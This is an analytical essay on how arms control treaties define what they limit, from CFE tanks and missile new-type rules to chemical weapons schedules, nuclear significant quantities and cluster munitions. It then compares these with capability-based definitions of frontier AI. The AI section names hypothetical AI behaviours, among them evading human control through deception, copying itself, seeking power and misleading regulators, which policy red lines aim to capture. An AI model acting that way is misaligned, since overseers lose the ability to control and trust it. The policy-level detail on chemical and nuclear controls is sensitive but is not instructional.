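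Troop carriers were harder to classify because armies use the same chassis for command posts, radio vans and repair vehicles. The treaty called these "look-alikes" and exempted them from the ceilings. A vehicle qualified if it had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and had been built or altered so that it could not carry an infantry squad. According to *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, a schedule to British legislation, inspectors could check a vehicle by having the owner open its doors and hatches and looking in from outside, though the owner could cover sensitive equipment.

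The exemption applied only to variants on the list. *Article XXII*, an article-by-article analysis kept by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of the BTR-40, a Soviet troop carrier. The protocol lists its command-post version, the BTR-40 CP, as a look-alike. Every other version counted towards the ceiling, even if it could not serve as a troop carrier. The parties accepted this over-inclusion because they would otherwise have had to argue on the spot about what each vehicle could do.

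The same analysis recounts a dispute over the MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet vehicle that could carry troops or tow guns. The Soviet Union owned 10,200 of them, used most as tractors and wanted them all exempted. NATO's members agreed to exempt those that could no longer carry a squad. The protocol requires the owner to remove the seats on the left side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The Soviet Union reported that it had altered all but 1,300 by the day it signed. An army could cut the racks out again, but doing that to thousands of vehicles would take time and inspectors might notice.

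These definitions worked well. Simonet (2025) credits the treaty with helping to eliminate more than 72,000 pieces of equipment and enabling more than 5,500 on-site inspections over twenty years. The worst early dispute was about whose tanks counted, and nobody denied that the vehicles were tanks. The Soviet Union had transferred three army divisions to its navy's coastal defence forces and argued that their equipment fell outside the ceilings. In 1991 it agreed to make equivalent reductions.

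Russia suspended the CFE Treaty on 12 December 2007, and the UK government's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (2016) has no Russian figures after that date. Russia withdrew in 2023. Its complaints were about NATO's enlargement and limits on where it could station troops, and had little to do with how the treaty defined a tank. The fixed categories did become outdated, however. Watson (2020) lists the failure to cover new technologies and new kinds of combat among the reasons conventional arms control in Europe had weakened.

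### Bombers that a satellite can tell apart

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union would not let each other's inspectors in, so their treaties could limit only what satellites, radars and listening posts could observe. This made bombers hard to limit, because both air forces also used bomber airframes for other jobs.

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), signed in June 1979, limited missile launchers and heavy bombers. The treaty's text (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1979) names the existing heavy bombers as the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. An aircraft of the same type also counted unless it had "functionally related observable differences", which were visible features showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission.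 The lack of a bomb bay might be one such feature.

The Soviet Union promised to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The parties exempted by name the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft derived from the Tupolev-95.

The treaty had a weaker rule for telling existing bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without. Any externally observable difference was enough, even if it didn't affect what the aircraft could do. The US Air Force gave its cruise-missile B-52Gs a curved fairing where the wing meets the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could count them. Because the fairing only marked the aircraft, a country that wanted to cheat could have left it off. A functional difference is harder to fake because the country has to give up some of what the aircraft can do.

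Neither method worked for the Soviet Tupolev-22M bomber, known in the West as the Backfire. American officials suspected that it could reach the United States, which Soviet officials denied. This was a question of fact, but American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves about the aircraft's range. The treaty left the Backfire out. Instead, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave President Carter a written statement that his country would build no more than 30 a year and would not give the aircraft the ability to strike American territory.

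### When an altered missile becomes a new one

SALT II let each side test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), so it needed a rule to distinguish a new missile from an improved old one. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant from those already tested, or if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them) differed from theirs by more than 5%.

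Neither country ratified the treaty, but both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The 5% rule still caused one of the main quarrels. The Soviet Union declared the missile NATO called the SS-24 as its one new type, then tested another, the SS-25, which it described as a modernised SS-13. The Reagan administration accused it of breaking the limit, saying the SS-25's throw-weight was more than 5% above the SS-13's. Both governments accepted the rule but disagreed about how much the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s, could carry. American analysts had to work that out from old observations, and Soviet engineers were encrypting much of the radio data from newer tests.

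The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, has an annex defining 124 terms, set out in the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*. START I's test for a new type of missile measures much the same features as SALT II's test but uses different margins.

| Feature | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change |
| Type of propellant | Any change | Any change |
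| Launch weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the missile without its front section or for the first stage |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changes by 5% or more |

Suppose a missile has a first stage 8 metres long and a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. If engineers raise its throw-weight to 1,250 kilograms with a lighter casing, it stays the same type under START I. It becomes a new type if they also lengthen or shorten the first stage by 40 centimetres.

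The wider margins probably reflect a change in how a government could gain from misclassifying a missile. SALT II mostly banned new types, so a government might present a new missile as an existing type. START I allowed new types and counted warheads by missile type, so a government could gain by presenting an existing missile as a new type and declaring fewer warheads for it. A 5% margin would have made that too easy.

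START I also addressed the lack of data behind the SS-25 dispute. It banned the encryption of test data, with limited exceptions, and stopped governments from understating a new missile's throw-weight by testing it with a light load. Under the US State Department's *Throw-weight Protocol*, the greatest throw-weight shown in tests of a new ICBM had to be at least the maximum it could carry a distance of 11,000 kilometres.

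### Using size as a presumption

START I defined a heavy bomber by what it could do, counting any bomber whose type had a range above 8,000 kilometres or carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The annex defines range as the distance the aircraft can fly without refuelling while carrying 7,500 kilograms of weapons and landing with no more than 5% of its fuel left. A satellite can measure an aircraft's outline from above, but none of these features. The treaty presumed that any bomber type with an outline of more than 310 square metres was a heavy bomber, unless its owner gave the other side information that satisfied it otherwise.

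This was better than a simple size limit because the parties kept range, the property they cared about, as the legal test and used size only to assign the burden of proof. A harmless large aircraft could still be exempted, and a small aircraft with a long range was still legally covered, though the other side had to find the evidence.

The treaty also improved on SALT II's use of observable differences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that items that had to be "distinguishable" needed a functional difference. If that difference was internal, the owner also had to add an external sign. Inspectors could now visit and check both the difference and the sign.

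A precise definition can also hide an exception made for one side's benefit. START I covers an air-launched cruise missile only if its type was flight-tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986, a date unrelated to how dangerous the missile is. According to the same analysis, the American side chose the date to exclude the Tomahawk, a naval missile that it had tested from an aircraft earlier.

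### New START and its expiry

New START, signed in April 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. It also set a limit of 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The treaty dropped many of START I's detailed rules, which worried some American critics. New Paradigms Forum's *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* questioned whether it would count a missile launched from a train. START I had defined rail-mobile launchers, but New START defined a mobile launcher as a self-propelled vehicle, which a railcar is not. The Obama administration answered that a broader definition still applied, because an ICBM launcher was any device "intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch an ICBM". This answer was sound, and it relied on a functional definition to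 cover a case that the structural definitions missed.

In 2018 President Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, both meant to travel between continents. New START did not limit either weapon, because neither was a ballistic missile or a bomber.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and no treaty replaced it. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump declined to extend the treaty when it expired and called for experts to work on a new one. The two countries still share definitions of missiles and bombers developed over decades, but the last binding limits that used them ended with the treaty.

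### The 500-kilometre line

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles defined by their range. The text published by the Reagan Library (1987) commits the two sides to eliminate their "intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles". These were ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban applied regardless of warhead, so nobody had to prove that a missile was nuclear. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

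Range is a capability, so the treaty had to define it in a way the other side could determine. For a ballistic missile not named in the treaty, range meant the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. For a cruise missile, it meant the distance the missile could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. If one missile fell within the banned range, every missile of that type was treated as doing so (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects in the air or in space were exempt.

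Both limits of the range band caused problems. Soviet officers said their Oka missile flew only about 400 kilometres, while American officials put its range at 500. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, settled the dispute by agreeing to list the Oka by name in the treaty.

At the upper end, Russia tested its RS-26 missile to about 5,800 kilometres in 2012, then flew it repeatedly to about 2,000. Because the treaty classified missiles by their longest test flight, the RS-26 was legally an ICBM, even if it was well suited to striking targets in Europe. Critics called this circumvention, but the American government accepted the classification. Nobody disputed the flights, so the critics were objecting to where the drafters had drawn the line.

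The treaty ended over a dispute about a cruise missile. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one with a range the treaty banned, and repeated the finding in its compliance reports for 2015, 2016 and 2017, as Russia Matters recounts. At first the United States would not identify the missile publicly, for fear of revealing how it knew. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that American officials eventually gave its Russian designation, 9M729, and said it was distinct from both the RS-26 and the R-500, an existing cruise missile whose stated range was just below 500 kilometres.

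The American explanation was based on a treaty provision that let a party test sea-launched and air-launched cruise missiles on land, to any distance, from a fixed launcher used only for tests. In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile to shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a ground-launched missile with a banned range.

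Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and the missile's container to journalists and foreign officials. American officials stayed away and said that a static display could not prove how far a missile flies. Both governments agreed on what the treaty prohibited and disagreed only about the missile's range. The treaty's inspections might have helped, but they had ended in 2001, when the parties believed that the banned missiles were gone. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which, if true, means the American accusation was correct.

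Russia's counterclaims were mostly about the wording. It argued that American armed drones such as the Reaper were banned cruise missiles. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it covered those that deliver weapons. An armed drone fits that wording. American officials answered that a missile makes a one-way trip, whereas a drone returns and lands. The text alone favours Russia's reading, but the American reading fits the treaty's purpose and the ordinary meaning of "missile". The drafters of START I avoided this ambiguity in 1991 by defining a cruise missile as "a missile that is" such a vehicle, which, according to the analysis of the START I annex, separates cruise missiles from remotely piloted aeroplanes.

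The argument over launchers was about both the treaty's wording and the facts. The United States had installed a missile defence site in Romania and was building another in Poland, both using a version of the Mk 41 launcher. Warships use the Mk 41 to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly far beyond 500 kilometres, so Russia said the sites contained banned launchers. The United States replied that the land-based launchers had fired only interceptors and lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. Under the treaty, whether a launcher was banned depended partly on what it had contained or fired. This favoured the American position, but Russia had no right to inspect the equipment at the sites. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty lapsed, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from a Mk 41 on land. The Pentagon said that this launcher was not set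 up like the ones in Romania and Poland.

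## Treaties that prohibit by purpose and inspect by list

The Biological Weapons Convention's functional definition covers any germ weapon that someone might invent, but it gives governments nothing to count. The naval treaties set limits on measurable features, and designers designed ships to get around the limits. Some treaties use a functional definition to determine what is illegal and a structural list to determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go. A state that designs a weapon to stay off the list still breaks the treaty, though inspectors are less likely to find out.

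The fullest example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) reports that the parties declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and that the United States destroyed the last of that stock in July 2023.

### The chemical weapons definition step by step

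Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention starts with a test of what a chemical can do. In the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, a toxic chemical is any chemical whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. A precursor is any reactant that takes part in making one, at any stage. TNT's blast does not make it a toxic chemical, and a herbicide that harms only plants is not one either. But the test alone would cover bleach, petrol and much of what the chemical industry makes.

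The general purpose criterion then narrows the definition. Toxic chemicals and precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. The convention permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
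- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

A laboratory that tests gas masks can therefore justify a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, but not a tonne. Article II separately covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to do harm through toxic chemicals, so an artillery shell built to spread sarin is a chemical weapon even when empty.

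The exception for law enforcement has been the most disputed. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding more than 800 hostages, over 120 of whom died. Governments disagreed for years about whether police could lawfully use such chemicals. In 2021 the parties voted 85 to 10, with many abstaining or absent, that the exception does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

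### The schedules

The convention's inspectors work mainly from three lists, called schedules, in a technical annex. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". It also gives the criteria for each list, which weigh a chemical's danger against its ordinary uses.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, that have little or no permitted use and that armies have used or developed as weapons, or that closely resemble such weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that companies do not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The controls are looser for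 schedules whose chemicals have more legitimate use. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, while a plant must declare a Schedule 3 chemical only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of it in a year.

Many entries describe a family of molecules instead of naming one. Sarin and a related nerve agent, soman, have the same core of phosphorus, oxygen and fluorine. Their entry fixes that core and lets two attached groups vary. One can be any of four small carbon groups, and the other can be any carbon chain or ring of up to ten atoms. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, puts the number of possible chains at 879, leaving out rings. The entry therefore covers at least

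4 × 879 = 3,516 molecules

A chemist who slightly changes one of sarin's side groups, hoping to make an unlisted agent, will probably produce another molecule in the same entry. This makes a listed chemical family much harder to design around than a weight limit. The entry is also over-inclusive, since it covers many molecules that nobody has made or tested.

The convention also covers plants that make nothing on its lists. A plant that synthesises more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in a year must declare itself and may receive inspectors. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in nerve agents and mustard gas. Some of these plants could switch to making a weapon.

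### Chlorine under both tests

Chlorine is not in any of the schedules, and the broader declaration rule does not cover it either, because that rule applies only to organic chemicals. Suppose a waterworks keeps twenty cylinders of chlorine. The structural test quickly shows that nobody has to declare them. The functional test also clears the waterworks, because disinfecting water is a permitted purpose and twenty cylinders is a reasonable amount for it.

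Suppose an air force takes ten of the cylinders, fits them with tail fins and loads them onto helicopters. The chemical has not changed and is still not on any list. But the air force holds it for a purpose the convention does not permit, so it is a chemical weapon even before anyone drops it. The fins are also good evidence of that purpose, because a waterworks would not need them.

Something close to this happened in Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 and handed over most of its chemical arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* explains that the government did not have to declare or destroy its chlorine because the gas has civilian uses. After allegations of chlorine attacks began in 2014, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether attacks had taken place, and later a team to identify who was responsible.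 Kelle notes that the convention does not explicitly provide for these bodies and that governments differ in how far they accept them. In 2023 the second team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The convention's definition plainly covered the attack, but investigators did not establish what had happened until almost five years later.

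A chemical can also be on a list but have a permitted purpose. Schedule 1, the strictest list, includes a nitrogen mustard that doctors use to treat cancer, and a hospital pharmacy can legally stock it.

### What listing the Novichoks changed

"Novichok" is the popular name for several families of nerve agents that, according to former Soviet chemists, their country began developing in the 1970s. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) recount in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations on the convention. These governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new kind of weapon. Any public list has this weakness, because the governments that know most about a secret weapon may have good reasons to keep it off the list.

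In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing a Novichok and died. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the March attack, and Russia denied involvement.

The Novichok used in Salisbury was on no schedule, but Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the general purpose criterion already prohibited the use of such agents as weapons. It also prohibited any stock held for killing people. The parties still wanted Novichoks on Schedule 1, and two rival proposals defined the same danger in very different ways.

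The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad families. Each had a fixed core and four side groups that could vary. Two of the groups could be hydrogen or any of the 879 chains, which gives 880 options each. The other two are attached to the same nitrogen atom, so their order does not matter and they form 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 different pairs. By Kelle's calculation, that makes

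880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion possible molecules

for a family, even without rings. Russia's proposal covered seven molecules from the same two families, because it allowed side groups of only one or two carbon atoms. It also included some unrelated chemicals. Russian diplomats objected that the broad families would take in substances of fairly low toxicity. They were probably right, but the objection carries little weight here. Few people have a legitimate use for any of these molecules, so over-inclusion costs industry almost nothing, while a list of seven would have invited chemists to make an eighth.

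On 27 November 2019 the parties adopted both sets of changes by consensus, after Russia dropped one disputed group of chemicals. These were the first changes the parties had ever made to the schedules. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) covers the Western proposal, and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) covers the Russian one. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) lists the two broad families as entries 13 and 14, and a single further Novichok as entry 15.

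The listing made Novichoks easier to monitor. From 7 June 2020, states had to declare facilities that made or held the new Schedule 1 chemicals, open them to inspection and report each year's planned work in advance. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023, including 84 from the new entries. Without the listing, governments might not have learned about some of this work.

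The new duties had gaps. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare them. States also did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia announced plans in April 2018 to demolish the Shikhany research centre, where the former chemists say the Novichoks originated.

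They also warned in their April 2020 article that the new list was incomplete. Entry 15 covered one molecule but not its close relatives, and a similar family was missing altogether. That August, ten weeks after the listing took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. OPCW (2020) reported that his blood and urine contained traces of a nerve agent that resembled the chemicals in entries 14 and 15 but was not in the annex. Using it to poison someone was still as illegal as using sarin. The published summary did not give the agent's structure, but one combining features of those two entries would fit the family that the article had described as missing.

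### Counting plutonium instead of bombs

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 similarly separates prohibition from inspection. Article I, as quoted in Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026), forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone. Article II forbids all other parties to make or acquire them. The treaty defines neither term. The words "other nuclear explosive devices" prevent parties from claiming an exemption for devices with a peaceful purpose. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and a device built for that could also destroy a city.

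Article IV protects the right to use nuclear energy for "peaceful purposes". That phrase has no globally accepted definition, according to *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law journal article that gives naval reactor fuel as a hard case. A submarine's reactor is military, but it is not a bomb. Under the standard inspection agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection while the material powers a submarine, provided the state promises not to use it for explosives.

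Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly avoid these questions by counting nuclear material. The agency's founding statute defines "special fissionable material" as plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything containing them. Every nuclear bomb built so far has contained some of it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets a "significant quantity" for each material, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out someone making a nuclear explosive.

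| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to turn it into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 months from used reactor fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 months from used reactor fuel |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

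These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, so they are not critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors use them to plan how often to visit and how accurately to measure. They aim to notice a missing significant quantity before a state could turn it into a weapon.

A bomb can also be made with less than a significant quantity, as Moore (2025) stresses in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms in its own planning. If the IAEA also adopted 4 kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. A proxy can therefore stay too high, even when everyone can see that it is, because a lower one would cost more to enforce.

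The amount of uranium that counts as a significant quantity roughly triples just below the 20% line, although the material is almost identical. At exactly 20% enrichment, a significant quantity is 25 ÷ 0.20 = 125 kilograms of uranium. At 19.75%, a level reactor designers choose to stay under the line, it is 75 ÷ 0.1975, or about 380 kilograms. Moore was responding to an article about the weapons potential of uranium just below the line.

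The definition of special fissionable material also leaves out neptunium and americium, two elements that form in reactors and might work in a bomb. The IAEA monitors separated stocks of them under a different scheme, without the full accounting it applies to plutonium.

### When the features decide what is legal

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in May 2008, gives its list a more dangerous job. A cluster munition is a bomb or shell that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. These can hit civilians across a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill people years later. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans weapons designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It then exempts any weapon that has five features "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the dangers of unexploded submunitions:

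- fewer than ten submunitions
- a weight of more than 4 kilograms for each submunition
- a design that lets each submunition detect and attack a single target
- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each
- an electronic feature that disables each one, for instance when its battery runs out

The features are proxies for a humanitarian effect. The negotiators had reason to distrust the obvious alternative, a maximum failure rate. The Israeli M85 submunition had a self-destruct device, and its makers put the failure rate at about 1%. Researchers who examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war found that around 10% had failed. An inspector can count submunitions and look for a battery, but a measured failure rate depends on who tests the submunitions and on what kind of ground.

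Critics object that the exemption depends on how a weapon is built and not on what happens when soldiers fire it. The treaty does not require exempt weapons to pass any test. The exemption's numerical limits also happened to suit two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, which each carry two submunitions, and governments that owned such shells took part in the negotiations. There is little public evidence on how often these submunitions fail in combat, so nobody outside the armies can say with confidence whether the five features work as intended.

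The critics have a point, because an error in this list does more damage than one in the chemical schedules. A nerve agent is illegal even if it is missing from Schedule 1. But on the most natural reading of the text, a shell with all five features is lawful even if half its submunitions fail to explode, because the stated aim explains the list and does not add a sixth condition. The drafters limited the risk by requiring all five features together, so a manufacturer cannot escape the ban just by adding a self-destruct device to an old design.

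### What inspectors can count

In the talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, Western governments worried that a list would replace the prohibition. The lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention have not legally replaced its prohibition. Russia denied poisoning the Skripals and Syria denied dropping chlorine, but neither based its defence on the claim that an unlisted chemical was lawful.

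Attention has still drifted towards the list. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked into reports of Novichoks in 2011 but could not verify them, and the organisation did not take the matter up until after the Salisbury attack. Kelle, a former OPCW official, also gives a practical reason for the drift. Chemists can usually tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, but the officials who oversee trade and industry often cannot. They prefer plain lists of names, and a family of 300 billion molecules is too large to list that way. Kelle urged the parties to reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their review conference in May 2023, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

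Nuclear inspectors had already made a similar mistake. Until the 1990s they concentrated on the material and sites that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they found that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they visited regularly. The IAEA did not need to change its definition of the material, but it had to start looking for material and activities that states had not declared. It began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model protocol that gave its inspectors more information and wider access.

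Even a good list helps inspectors only if the weapon needs something scarce that they can count. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, a state needs a reactor to make it, and each bomb takes kilograms. Sarin is a weaker case, but its final precursors have few other uses and are also on Schedule 1. Chlorine and bacteria have no such bottleneck. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year, and anyone with a starter culture and a fermenter can multiply bacteria. Advocates of limits on AI often look to advanced chips because they see them as a scarce, countable input like plutonium.

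Counting also becomes less useful as the amount needed for harm gets smaller. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections were designed to find arsenals, and they helped to eliminate more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. But a research laboratory can make 100 grams of nerve agent each year without declaring anything, which is many times the amount in the perfume bottle that killed Dawn Sturgess.

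## Defining frontier AI by what it can do

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a new nerve agent held for use as a weapon, however it was made. People who want to define frontier AI by capability want the same breadth. They argue that a model that can guide an amateur through making a virus is dangerous because of that ability, whether its developer achieved it through an enormous training run, better data or a better algorithm. A definition based on size would miss a small model with the same ability, and it might burden a large one that can do no serious harm.

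Capability definitions come in several forms. An absolute definition lists abilities that are dangerous in themselves. A relative definition compares a model with the best models of its time. An outcome-based definition covers any system that could cause a specified effect, such as human extinction.

### Naming the dangerous abilities

An early and influential absolute definition comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that its developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous abilities were:

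- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with little instruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on an unprecedented and catastrophic scale
- evading human control through deception

They chose the word "could" so that developers would assess a model before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. In 2023 they thought no released model had such abilities yet, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. The word also makes the definition over-inclusive, because a harmless model counts until someone shows that it is harmless.

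The word "foundation" excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. In one case, researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, some of them known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues argued that anyone who builds such a tool intends the harm or can foresee it, so more targeted laws suit it better. A general model that someone could adapt to a narrow but dangerous task still counts as frontier AI.

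They also admitted that their definition was too vague for a law. A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it, but the list might grow until it burdened harmless work, or fail to keep up with the technology. Which capabilities counted as dangerous would also depend on society's defences, because a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used it to repair them. They were not fully satisfied with any of these options. Some of them worked for AI companies. In a shorter piece also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager wrote that suspicion of this involvement was healthy.

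A red line is an absolute definition with a ban attached. In September 2025 a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Its more than 200 signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The call does not name the lines. The organisers offered examples elsewhere but left the choice to governments, and Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* treated that choice as the hard part. Leaving the lines unspecified probably made it easier to collect signatures, but a line has to be specified before anyone can judge whether it is verifiable.

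Chinese and Western scientists had been more specific in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reproduce their five lines. Under these, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence
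- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

A system could cross the line on cyberattacks without ever attacking anyone, because that line is about ability, but it would cross the line on power only if it tried to seize power.

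### Comparing a model with its rivals

Governments first agreed on a relative definition at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also included narrow AI with harmful abilities at that level. Computer Weekly reported that these governments saw substantial risks in deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. The signatories did not specify whether "today's" meant November 2023 or the day someone applies the definition. The threshold is fixed on the first reading, and nearly every leading model since has met it, while on the second it rises with each new model.

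In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments used almost the same comparison but left out narrow AI and dropped "today's", which suggests a bar that moves as models advance. The EU's AI Act makes a similar comparison with the term "high-impact capabilities". The governments in Seoul also described a danger in absolute terms, agreeing that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped "non-state actors" to make or use chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement.

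None of these texts explains how to compare two models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, has a more exact test. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities.

Suppose the parties agree to use one score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best public model scores 60 in July 2025, and a better one scores 80 in July 2026. In August 2026, a developer releases a model that scores 65. It counts as frontier because it beats everything that has been out for a year. By August 2027 it no longer counts, even though it has not changed, because the model that scored 80 has been out for more than a year.

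*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to decide which companies should face outside audits. The test covers any general-purpose model or system that is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across a wide range of benchmarks. Because it includes systems, a developer could bring an older model back under the definition by giving it better tools.

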